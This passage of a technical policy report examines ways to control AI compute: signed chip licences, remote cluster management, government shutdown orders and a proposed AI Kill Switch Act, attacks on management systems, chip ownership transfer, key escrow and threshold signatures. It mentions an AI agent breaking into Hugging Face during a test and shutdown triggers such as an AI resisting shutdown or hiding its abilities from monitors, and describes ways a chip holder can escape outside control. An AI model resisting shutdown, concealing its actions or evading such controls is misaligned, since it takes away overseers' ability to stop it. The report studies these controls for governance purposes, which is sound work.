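| The authority's private key, by theft | The authority's systems or staff | Unlimited licences, until owners install firmware with a new public key | Unlimited licences for every chip with the matching public key, permanently |
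| The authority's private key, by destroying every copy | The authority's systems and backups | Chips stop as licences run out, but new firmware could revive them | Chips stop permanently |
| The maker's firmware signing key | The maker's systems or staff | Firmware with no licence check | None on the blocks, which do not rely on firmware |
| A flaw in the firmware | Control of the server | Every chip that still accepts the faulty version | None on the blocks |
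| The meter or the halting mechanism | Physical possession of each chip | One chip runs without limit | Little, unless the attacker defeats most of the blocks |
| The chip's design, before manufacture | The designer or the factory | A hidden way round the check | A hidden way round the blocks, or a means of misusing them |

By destroying the keys, an enemy of the country that hosts a cluster could shut the cluster down permanently without going near it, even with no interest in using the chips. To guard against this, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, although each copy is another that somebody could steal. Petrie also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a theft.

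### Who would issue the licences

A chip checks the signature on a licence, so whoever can make that signature controls the chip, even if they are foolish or corrupt. CNAS would allow either the manufacturer or a regulator to issue licences. Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open which of them should do so, but the 2024 paper argues against letting the manufacturer issue licences, because it might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. The regulator would instead sign the licences, and the manufacturer's servers would only deliver them.

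The firmware design does not fully separate the regulator's power from the manufacturer's, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. NVIDIA could therefore replace the key in a later version, and a government with authority over NVIDIA could order it to. An international body that used this design to license NVIDIA's chips would depend on the continued consent of the United States. Wiring the key into the silicon would remove that dependence once the chips had left the factory, provided they contained the right key.

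#### The "pause button"

Al Ramiah and colleagues want licences to form part of a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting AI training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. One co-author is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt. A national regulator or a treaty body would set a quota of operations for each chip. When a chip had used its quota, its operator would apply for another licence, and in normal times approval could be automatic. The authority could refuse if the chip had moved to a forbidden country or belonged to a forbidden user. To pause AI development generally, it would stop renewing licences.

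The proposal combines licences with registers of chips, checks on customers, export controls and limits on chip production, because a licence has no effect on a chip made without the licence check. According to the proposal, any fixed ceiling on computing will also become outdated, since better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing. The authority would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would cause a new political dispute among its members.

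#### Foster's proposal

In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting without a proper licence. The licence check would be technically harder. When Foster and his colleagues introduced their bill later that month, it required only a study of licensing. He plans a bill for 2027 that would make licences compulsory.

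Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers, described a scheme in which each GPU would check its licence at startup, using a timer that its owner could not alter. The owner would renew the licence about every six months. Foster said that NVIDIA's GPU modules already contain such a timer. The scheme would also need a secure boot process that nobody could bypass, and he found NVIDIA's public documents unclear about a debugging mode that seemed to let users bypass it.

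Governments could use each renewal to enforce other rules. If a company stopped reporting what it did with its chips, officials could raise the matter when its licence came up for renewal. Foster did not want the US president alone to decide who could run AI chips. He suggested splitting the signing power among six of the countries that control the supply chain, so that any four could issue a licence.

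If the licence is checked only at startup, a server that started the day before its licence expired could keep working until someone restarted it, which might be long enough to finish training a model. Petrie's meters avoid this by counting while the chip works. Foster offered the startup check as an example, so a bill could require repeated checks against the timer instead. Even with repeated checks, a chip stolen just after renewal would work for six months.

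Another bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government stop AI systems without changing any chips. Introduced in July 2026, it would require the companies behind the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That could work much faster than waiting for a six-month licence to expire, but only against a company that American courts can reach.

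## Remote management of servers and clusters

The operator of a large cluster can already stop it remotely. Administrators of a 1,250-server cluster, for example, use ordinary maintenance tools to install software, restart machines and cut the power over a network. A government that can give the operator orders can therefore have the chips stopped without changing their design. An intruder who takes over the same tools can also stop the chips or damage them.

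### The layers of control

The lowest layer is the management controller inside each server. It has its own network connection and runs whenever the server has mains power, so administrators can reach it even if the main processor is off or has crashed.

Logging in to 1,250 controllers one at a time would take too long, so operators use software that sends commands to all of them. NVIDIA sells a package called Mission Control for its own servers and racks. In NVIDIA's documented design, a pair of servers called head nodes install operating systems, update firmware, monitor the hardware and manage its power. A job scheduler, either Slurm or run:ai, assigns work to machines. Separate tools manage the network switches.

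An administrator can see a great deal from one screen. NVIDIA's manual (2025) shows a rack with 18 compute trays, nine switches and 72 GPUs, and lists the load, temperature and power draw of individual GPUs. The 10,000 accelerators in the example would need 139 racks of this kind.

These racks can also shut off automatically, because they use liquid cooling and a leak could destroy them. According to NVIDIA, when Mission Control detects a leak in a rack, it immediately cuts the output of the rack's power shelves. It then notifies the building management system, which opens the rack's circuit breakers and closes the coolant valves. If the leak affects a whole row of racks, the building system cuts power to the row. The two systems exchange messages through a server that the customer provides, which NVIDIA recommends protecting with a firewall and encryption. Anyone who could send convincing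 false leak reports through that server might be able to shut down racks.

#### Who holds the credentials

NVIDIA makes Mission Control, but customers hold the credentials. The hardware recovery component, for example, puts an agent on every computer it manages and can install firmware on compute trays and switches. According to NVIDIA's installation guide, these agents take instructions only from a program on the customer's own servers, and the customer creates the user accounts and supplies the certificates.

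NVIDIA can withhold the software. Customers need an NVIDIA access token to download the recovery component, and a licence to use Mission Control. Without that licence, the management software disables rack power control, firmware installation on GB200 systems and the link to the building system. Administrators would then need more effort to manage the servers, but the GPUs would still work.

The table shows who would usually hold the credentials for each layer in the example, and what they could do with them.

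| Layer | Usual holder of the credentials | Observe | Withhold | Alter | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Cloud company | Temperature, faults, power state | No | Server firmware and settings | Yes, each server |
| Firmware update system | Cloud company, though the maker signs GPU firmware | Installed versions | Updates | Yes, with signed firmware | Only through a faulty or restrictive version |
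| Job scheduler | Cloud company, or a tenant that runs its own | Who is running which jobs | Computing time | Priorities and limits | The job, but not the chip |
| Network switches | Cloud company | Traffic between servers | Connection to the cluster | Routes | Jobs that need many servers |
| Cloud accounts | Cloud company, and the tenant for its own staff | Logins and rentals | The tenant's access | Permissions | The tenant's use of the machines |
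| Power and cooling | Data-centre operator | Power draw | Electricity | No | Yes, by the rack or row |

The cloud company has the strongest control in this table. It can cancel one training run through the scheduler without affecting anyone else's work, or switch off every server. Confidential computing does not prevent either, since it only keeps the tenant's work secret.

### Orders to the operator

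At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it did so late that evening. The order stopped both models within hours and required no change to any chip. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

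The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity, and the department has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security found the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere, including those inside the United States.

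Anthropic obeyed but disputed the reason. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the technique had uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). If Anthropic's account is right, its customers lost both models for more than two weeks because of a weak case that nobody outside the government had been able to examine. Imposing controls quickly is useful in an emergency, but it leaves little time to check whether the emergency is real.

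#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give shutdown orders their own legal basis, with published conditions and a right of appeal. As introduced, it applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, provided that the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices.

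These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down altogether. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model or giving it less computing power. It could issue an emergency order after determining that one of the following had happened outside a structured test:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
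- unintended behaviour by the system that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from those monitoring it;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for example through an audit or an inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also appeal to a federal court.

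The bill may not cover incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside testing.

The bill would probably not cover a company that only rents out chips either, so in the example an order would stop the AI developer's model but not the 10,000 accelerators. To switch off the chips, an authority would need a different legal power over the cloud company or the data centre.

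On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He may then be better placed to get it passed, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

Some Republicans also support a kill-switch requirement. Representative Brett Guthrie favours one, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). But in early December there was no clear consensus on which of the many AI proposals could pass, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing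 AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### When the holder refuses

A management command works only if it reaches the machine and the machine accepts it. Whoever holds the machine can prevent either if they want to escape outside control.

The simplest way is to isolate the management network. Management commands and training traffic normally use different networks, so the cloud company can disconnect the management network from the outside world and continue training. Its staff can still run everything from inside the building. NVIDIA's installation guide includes instructions for sites with no outside connection, so the company can isolate the network without losing its management tools.

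The holder can also change the credentials. If the cloud company gave a regulator a permanent administrator account so that the regulator could switch off servers without asking, the company's own administrators could delete that account in a minute. Until they did, attackers would have one more account they could steal.

Moving the hardware defeats the remaining controls, including control over power. Suppose thieves steal 250 of the servers, which contain the 2,000 missing accelerators, and the cloud company then obeys a government order and shuts down its other 1,000 servers. The thieves later plug in the stolen servers in another country and connect them to a new management server. The old data centre's circuit breakers can no longer cut power to them. The thieves may still have to get past the passwords stored in the management controllers, as an honest owner would after losing an administrator's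 credentials.

Fleet Intelligence might have shown that the 250 servers had stopped reporting, but only a control inside the chips, such as an operating licence, could still have shut them down. Orders to operators therefore suit an emergency in which the operator is honest and within reach of the courts, but they are nearly useless against smugglers.

### Attacks through management systems

Management tools are attractive to attackers because one administrator's account can affect thousands of machines, and the machines carry out commands from that account as normal maintenance.

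Attackers appear to have used a remote management service to wipe devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical technology, on 11 March 2026. An anonymous source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that they had sent a remote wipe command to every connected device through Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their employees' computers and phones. According to a report by the news site BleepingComputer, relayed by the security company SOCRadar, the attackers had taken over one administrator's account, used it to create another with the highest privileges, and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours.

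Stryker has confirmed the attack but not this full sequence of events. According to Arctic Wolf, the company told the US financial regulator that it had found no sign of ransomware or other malware. That fits the reported method, since an attacker who can use the company's own wipe command doesn't need malware. A pro-Iranian group called Handala claimed responsibility, but Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported on the day of the attack that neither the company nor any agency had confirmed an Iranian group's involvement.

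Stryker sent many of its staff home. Its medical devices kept working, but six days later its electronic ordering system was still offline and customers had to order through sales representatives (Paganini, 2026, *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*).

If the figure of 80,000 is right, the attackers wiped about 440 devices a minute. At that rate, wiping 1,250 servers would take less than three minutes. An AI cluster uses different management software, and its servers may respond more slowly, but an administrator who noticed the first failures would probably have little time to protect the remaining servers.

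#### Viasat's modems

Hackers carried out a similar attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. They entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network from which staff managed customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to tens of thousands of modems at once, overwriting data in the modems' memory and leaving the modems unable to connect. The attack cut off customers in Ukraine and across Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

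Viasat said that the attack had not permanently damaged the modems, but it still shipped almost 30,000 replacements to get customers back online quickly. A modem that cannot connect cannot download a repair, and a server with damaged firmware may also be impossible to repair remotely. An AI server costs far more to replace than a modem.

#### The AMI flaw

The attackers in both cases used the management system's normal commands after getting inside. A flaw in a management controller can let an attacker in without a password. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed such a flaw in MegaRAC, management-controller software that the American firm AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach an affected controller over a network could bypass its login and take control of the server. Eclypsium warned that an attacker could install malicious firmware, make the server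 restart endlessly or damage it physically. The affected models include HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs.

AMI released a fix that month, but each server maker had to adapt it and each owner had to install it. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, but did not publish the number of victims. The flaw let attackers bypass the checks on the server's management and switch off a GPU. It did not let them forge the GPU's firmware, because it did not break the GPU's own check of NVIDIA's signatures.

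#### CrowdStrike's faulty update

A management system can cause the same kind of damage by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its software to customers' Windows computers. The computers crashed and many could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected about 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

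Staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand because the machines could not stay connected long enough to receive a correction. Those with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again. An attacker with access to the update system could have caused at least as much damage, and might have sent an update that was harder to remove.

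### Defences and their cost in speed

Operators can make these attacks harder without changing the chips. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for AI cloud companies, tells them to:

- put management controllers on a restricted network that nobody can reach directly from the internet or the company's offices;
- let administrators enter that network only through a jump host, a single well-protected server;
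- require more than a password to log in to any administrative tool;
- separate the systems that manage the cluster from those that tenants use;
- keep records of administrators' actions for at least 30 days.

A restricted network would have protected a server with the AMI flaw from most outsiders. But the attackers who breached Viasat reached the management network through the remote-access device meant to guard it. The records help investigators, but an attacker who can wipe a cluster in minutes will finish before anyone reads them.

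To limit the damage that a stolen administrator's account can do, the operator can also require a second administrator to approve any command that affects many machines, and limit how many machines a command reaches at once. Staged updates apply this kind of limit. The cloud company might install new firmware on 13 of its 1,250 servers, wait a day, install it on another 125, and wait another day before updating the rest. A fault like CrowdStrike's would probably show up on the first 13. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its accident.

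These defences also delay legitimate commands. In the example, a fix for a dangerous flaw would take two days to reach most of the servers. Shutdowns can be delayed too. Suppose the management system can switch off at most 100 servers an hour. If the cloud company notices an intruder after 30 minutes, the intruder has switched off only 50 servers. But if the government orders an emergency halt, the last server stops after 12½ hours. Without the limit, either the attack or the halt might take only minutes.

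| Limit on shutdowns | Servers an intruder can stop in 30 minutes | Time to stop all 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 an hour | 50 | 12½ hours |
| 500 an hour | 250 | 2½ hours |
| 2,500 an hour | 1,250 | 30 minutes |

The cloud company can reduce this trade-off by setting different limits for different commands. A server that has lost power can usually restart once the power returns, though a training job loses any work done since it was last saved. A server with erased disks or damaged firmware takes much longer to repair. It therefore makes sense to let two administrators switch off the whole cluster at once, but make them install firmware or erase disks in stages. This would allow a fast emergency halt. An intruder could still cause an outage, but it would be shorter than Stryker's or Viasat's.

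Requiring a second person's approval can also delay urgent work at night, when that person may be asleep. If the jump host fails or an attacker disables it, administrators lose their access to the servers. Operators therefore often keep a separate emergency route with its own credentials, which need as much protection as the usual ones.

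## Recovery keys, key escrow and change of ownership

Administrators can lose the credentials for a cluster's emergency access route as well as their normal ones, so operators keep a recovery key, a reserve secret that restores access. A regulator that held recovery keys for all 10,000 accelerators in the example might hope to use them on the 2,000 that went missing. Whether it could depends on what the keys recover, because engineers use "recovery" for at least four different things.

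### Four kinds of recovery

| What someone recovers | What they usually need | What an outside body could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data on an encrypted disk | The disk's recovery key, and the disk | Read the data |
| An administrator's access to a server | A recovery key and a way to reach the machine | Anything an administrator can do, including switching the server off |
| Firmware, after damage or tampering | A correctly signed copy and a way to install it | Get the device working again |
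| Ownership of a device | The old owner's signature or, in some designs, the maker's | Influence which firmware the device accepts from its next restart |

Only administrator access would return control of a running chip, and that control would last only until the chip's holder cut the connection or changed the credentials. A change of ownership takes effect when the chip restarts. Unlocking a disk gives no control over the chip, and reinstalling firmware gives control only if the new version contains a restriction.

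Some systems are designed so that administrators who lose access cannot regain it remotely. On IncusOS, an operating system for servers that host virtual machines, administrators identify themselves with a certificate and its private key. According to Linux Containers' *Emergency Procedure for a Lost Client Certificate*, someone who has lost these needs both the server's encryption recovery key and physical access to its console to regain access. Without the recovery key, they have to reinstall the system. If the cloud company used IncusOS, a regulator with recovery keys for all 1,250 servers would still have to send people to the machines, and it would not know where the 250 stolen ones were.

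Oracle's Roving Edge device, a portable server for use outside data centres, has something closer to a kill switch. A master key controls access to the device, which does not work until somebody unlocks it with a passphrase, according to Oracle's *Managing Roving Edge Infrastructure Device Master Keys*. An owner who fears that the device has been compromised can "shred" the key, which permanently deletes it and shuts the device down, according to Oracle's *Shredding the Master Key for Roving Edge Infrastructure Devices*. The command requires the existing passphrase and a computer connected to the device, so Oracle cannot use it on a stolen device.

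The shutdown is also reversible. Oracle's *Recovering Your Roving Edge Infrastructure Device After Shredding the Master Key* describes how the owner retrieves a recovery key, connects a computer to the device and sets a new passphrase. The recovery key may be in the customer's Oracle cloud account, or the customer may have protected it with their own key. An authority that held the only copy of the recovery key could decide whether a device ever worked again after its master key was shredded, but it could not shut down a working device.

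Firmware recovery also depends on whoever has the hardware. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their processors. If its firmware fails the signature check, it signals the rest of the chip that recovery is needed. The Open Compute Project's specification leaves the repair to other components, on the grounds that an attacker with physical possession could easily disable any recovery function, wherever the designers put it.

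### How a chip changes owners

A cloud company legally owns the accelerators it buys, but IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* defines the firmware's owner as whoever controls which firmware may run on the device. By that definition, NVIDIA keeps a large share of the ownership of every GPU it sells, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

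Caliptra divides this power between the chip's maker and its owner. When a chip starts, it checks a signature from each and loads the firmware only if both are valid, so neither can introduce a new version without the other's signature. The 2025 specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products as committed to the design. NVIDIA contributed to the specification but is not on that list.

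If a company burns its key into a chip's fuses, nobody can remove it, so the chip stays tied to that company even after resale. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes Caliptra's solution, which follows a specification that NVIDIA engineers wrote for the Open Compute Project. Caliptra uses a code key to check the owner's firmware and a lock key to authorise changes of ownership. The chip stores only the public half of each key.

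1. A new chip has no owner and accepts firmware that the maker has signed.
2. The buyer installs a code key. The chip forgets it when the power goes off.
3. If the buyer wants ownership to last, they install a lock key too. The chip now keeps both keys through power cuts.
4. To sell the chip, the owner requests a challenge from it, signs the challenge with the private half of the lock key and returns the answer. The chip erases the lock key, and it forgets the code key at the next power cut.
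5. The chip has no owner again, and the next buyer can install a code key.

The seller and buyer never have to exchange keys, and the maker is not involved. CHIPS Alliance, which maintains Caliptra, considers this essential for data centres that resell and refurbish hardware on a large scale.

Caliptra burns one fuse each time an owner locks or unlocks the chip. An odd number of burnt fuses means the chip has an owner. The count also helps authenticate the stored record of ownership, so an old record stops working once the count changes. The CHIPS Alliance *Integrator's Guide* recommends at least 64 fuses, enough for 32 rounds of locking and unlocking, and the reference design has 256. A chip that has used all its fuses can have an owner only until the next power cut.

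#### What the lock is worth after a theft

Whoever reaches a new chip first can claim it. The Open Compute Project acknowledges that someone who intercepts chips in transit could install their own keys and leave the buyer with hardware that will not start. If the 2,000 accelerators used this scheme and were stolen before the cloud company claimed them, the thieves could claim them instead and gain an owner's full technical control.

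If the cloud company had already locked the chips, the thieves could not install their own code key. But the chips would still start with the company's signed firmware and could go on training models, because the lock only restricts which firmware they run.

A regulator could hold the lock key and leave the code key with the cloud company, much as the specification suggests for an owner who rents a device to a tenant. The company could then run its chips and sign its own firmware, but would need the regulator's signature to transfer the chips. The regulator could also replace the company's code key with another, and after a restart the chip would reject the company's firmware. However, that command would have to go through the server, so an uncooperative company or a thief could block it.

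#### Whether the maker can override the owner

Owners sometimes lose their keys, so the Open Compute Project's specification includes an override. During repairs, the maker can use its own key to remove the owner's keys without the owner's consent. The maker may let buyers disable the override when they install a lock key, but does not have to. Buyers who disable it and then lose their lock key may be left with a device that nobody can release.

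CHIPS Alliance calls the maker's recovery key the "highest privilege key in the system". The key is optional in Caliptra, and a maker that leaves the relevant fuses blank cannot override anybody. Even where the key exists, CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* restricts its use to cases where a chip's ownership record is missing or damaged at startup. The management controller then relays a random challenge from the chip to the maker and returns the maker's signed answer. A backup copy of the record can repair the same fault without using the maker's key or changing the ownership.

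After an override, the chip has no owner until someone claims it. If it is in a smuggler's warehouse, the smuggler will probably claim it. The override would therefore do little to help an authority regain missing accelerators, and a thief who stole the maker's recovery key could use it to unlock chips in their possession.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, gives the maker less power. An owner who wants to sell signs an unlock command, and then either the owner or the maker endorses the buyer's keys. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* specifies that the maker can't unlock a chip that its owner has locked, even if the owner returns it for resale. The old owner's keys stay on the chip until the new owner's firmware has started successfully, in case something is wrong with the new keys.

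A later draft from OpenTitan describes the transfer as free of the manufacturer's "assistance (or interference)". It keeps one exception. If a fault leaves a chip without an owner and unable to accept one, the company that configured the product has to intervene. If the cloud company used this design and lost its unlock keys, the maker could not help it transfer the chips to a buyer.

### Key escrow

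An authority could also ask owners for copies of their keys. In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a key. Its supporters point out that employees die, leave or forget their passwords, and that a court may have good reason to order access when the owner refuses it. Escrow also works with existing hardware if the owner hands over the right key.

Microsoft holds many recovery keys for BitLocker, its disk encryption, because Windows users can back them up to its cloud. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that the company gave the FBI the keys to three laptops. Investigators in Guam had a warrant in a case of alleged fraud against a pandemic unemployment programme. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* reports that Microsoft receives about 20 such requests a year and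 often cannot help because the user never backed up a key.

Supporters of escrow think it should work this way, with a few requests a year, each backed by a legal order. But the keys only let the FBI read the laptops' disks, not control a computer remotely. The users most determined to keep investigators out can also avoid depositing a key, and a smuggler would avoid depositing one for an AI chip.

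#### The Clipper chip

The US government tried to close that gap in 1993 by building escrow into hardware. The National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip to encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government divided into two parts. NIST kept one part and the Treasury Department kept the other, and neither part was useful alone.

At the start of a call, a Clipper chip sent an access field containing the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's permanent key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts of the permanent key, combine them and decrypt the call. The receiving Clipper chip would not decrypt a call without a valid access field.

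The check on that field was weak. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that its checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. Using only their own device, a user could produce a false field that other devices accepted but investigators could not use, and so keep the protection of the government's cipher while avoiding the escrow. This took about 42 minutes on average on the prototype Blaze tested.

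Few customers outside government bought Clipper phones, and within a few years the administration had moved on to other plans. Blaze's discovery was one reason. Others were that outsiders could not examine the cipher, foreign buyers did not want a phone whose keys the US government held, and anyone could use other encryption instead. That last weakness matters less for AI chips, because a buyer who dislikes the controls on the best accelerators cannot download a substitute. NVIDIA still cites Clipper as a warning.

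#### The objections of 1997 and 2015

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Blaze, examined the plans that followed Clipper. Governments wanted access to encrypted data without the user's knowledge, at any hour and within about two hours of a request. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), the researchers argued that this would create a new route to the data that insiders could abuse, and collections of keys that would attract attackers. They also doubted that anyone could build the system securely for thousands of products, thousands of organisations holding keys and millions of users.

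According to the report, businesses need to be able to recover stored data but have no similar need to recover signature keys, since someone who loses one can make another and have it certified. A copied signature key also poses a different danger, because whoever has the copy can sign as the owner.

This objection applies to AI chips because the code key and the lock key in Caliptra's scheme are both signing keys. If a regulator kept copies of the cloud company's keys and malicious firmware appeared with the company's signature, nobody could prove which of them had signed it. An authority that wants power over a chip would do better to have its own key, with limited functions, so that others can tell its actions from the company's.

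*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report by fifteen experts including most of the earlier group, renewed the argument when police again sought access to encrypted messages. It warned that such access would undo good practice, such as discarding keys after use so that someone who later steals keys can't read old messages. The extra complexity would also create new flaws, and the stored keys would be a concentrated target for attackers. The report also raised the question of which governments should have access, since a company that gives keys to the US and British governments will find it hard to refuse the Chinese government.

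Some of this applies less to a key that can only stop chips, because victims notice its misuse as soon as their machines fail. A thief can use a stolen decryption key in secret on years of recorded messages. Deciding which government holds the key is at least as hard for chips, because one key could affect every cluster that depends on it.

### Threshold signatures

The main reply to these objections is to split the key so that no single person or government holds it. In a threshold signature scheme, each holder has a share of the private key and uses it to make part of a signature. The parts combine into an ordinary signature only if a set number of holders take part, and the chip checks that signature against one public key.

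The toy firmware update from earlier had a digest of 5, a private key of 7 and a signature of 14. Every calculation kept only the remainder after division by 33. Suppose the maker splits the private key into 2 and 5 and gives one to each of two officials.

- The first official raises the digest, 5, to the 2nd power and gets 25.
- The second official raises it to the 5th power, 3,125, and keeps the remainder, 23.
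- Anyone can multiply 25 by 23, which gives 575, and take the remainder. It is 14, the same signature as before.

Neither official has learned the other's number, and nobody has had to reassemble the private key. Clipper was weaker in this respect, because investigators reassembled a chip's key to use it. This toy version requires both officials to take part, but other schemes allow any three of five holders to sign.

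#### Three signatures out of five

Suppose each of the five holders has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, by theft, bribery or threats, and that these events are independent. An attacker needs at least three of them. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, and five ways to choose four:

- exactly three compromised: 10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> = 0.113%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 = 0.003%
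- all five: 0.05<sup>5</sup> = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12%, or once in roughly 860 years, compared with once in 20 years for a single holder.

This figure depends heavily on the key holders being independent of each other. If all five use the same model of signing device, and there is a 1% chance that somebody finds a flaw that opens all of them, the chance of misuse rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. Clipper's two key holders were both part of the US executive branch, so the president could give orders to both.

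The holders may also all rely on the same false information. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The thieves had tampered with the software that showed the signers the transaction, so the signers approved it themselves. Officials who each approve a firmware file on the word of the same engineer provide little more protection than one official would. They need to examine the file separately, on different equipment, which takes time that an emergency may not allow.

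#### Refusals to sign

A higher threshold makes misuse harder but makes it easier for a few holders to block legitimate use. In the next table, each holder again has a 5% chance of being compromised. For the last column, each also has a separate 10% chance of refusing or being unavailable to sign.

| Signatures required | Chance of misuse | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
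| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the inventors of these methods, divided the key needed to count the votes in its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares. One trustee lost their share, so the association had to hold the election again. It lowered the threshold to two out of three.

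Governments are also likely to refuse in groups. If three of the five holders belong to one alliance, together they can sign or block anything. When the holders can't agree, the chips keep running if the signature is an order to stop, but shut down if it is an operating licence.

Under Foster's suggestion that any four of six countries could issue licences, any three could shut down the chips by refusing to sign. In general, if k of n holders must sign, n − k + 1 refusals are enough. A high threshold protects against reckless approval of licences but makes a hostile shutdown easier. An attacker could cause a shutdown by disabling enough holders' equipment, without stealing any key shares.

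#### Shared control of flexHEGs

The same choice arises for flexHEGs, the proposed sealed chips with a second processor that supervises the first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, describes two kinds of agreement between states. In the first, the chips help each side verify that the other is complying. In the second, the chips themselves enforce international rules, which the parties can change through cryptographically signed updates.

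In an agreement of the second kind, whoever can sign the updates can change the rules that the chips enforce. A state is unlikely to accept rules that a rival can rewrite alone, so several states would have to share the signing power. If three out of five signatures were enough, a state's own clusters could have to enforce a rule that it had voted against, but if signing had to be unanimous, any one state could delay an urgent security fix.

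Designers could reduce this conflict by setting different thresholds for different actions. Two signatures might be enough for a short pause that ends automatically, while a new permanent restriction might require four. Each chip would then need several public keys and a reliable way to tell one kind of update from another, since a restriction disguised as a pause would need only two signatures.

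Any of these bodies would also have to protect its shares. OpenTitan's draft recommends the highest level of protection for the owner's main key and suggests storing it offline and requiring a quorum of several people to use it. An authority that signs licences every day could keep a main key offline and use it only to authorise and replace its working keys.

### If the authority loses its own key

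With a threshold of three out of five, an authority can lose two shares and still sign. The remaining holders can then create five new shares of the same private key, but they have to do this before a third share is lost. The public key stays the same, so nothing on the chips has to change. The old shares no longer work with the new ones.

If too many shares are lost, the authority needs a spare key that the chips already accept. Caliptra has 16 slots for checking a maker's public keys. If one key is lost or stolen, the chip can switch to another and permanently disable the first. According to the *Integrator's Guide*, moving to a new slot requires firmware signed with the new key and a change to a hardware setting. The authority would therefore need help from every server's operator. Honest operators would have until their licences expired to make the change.

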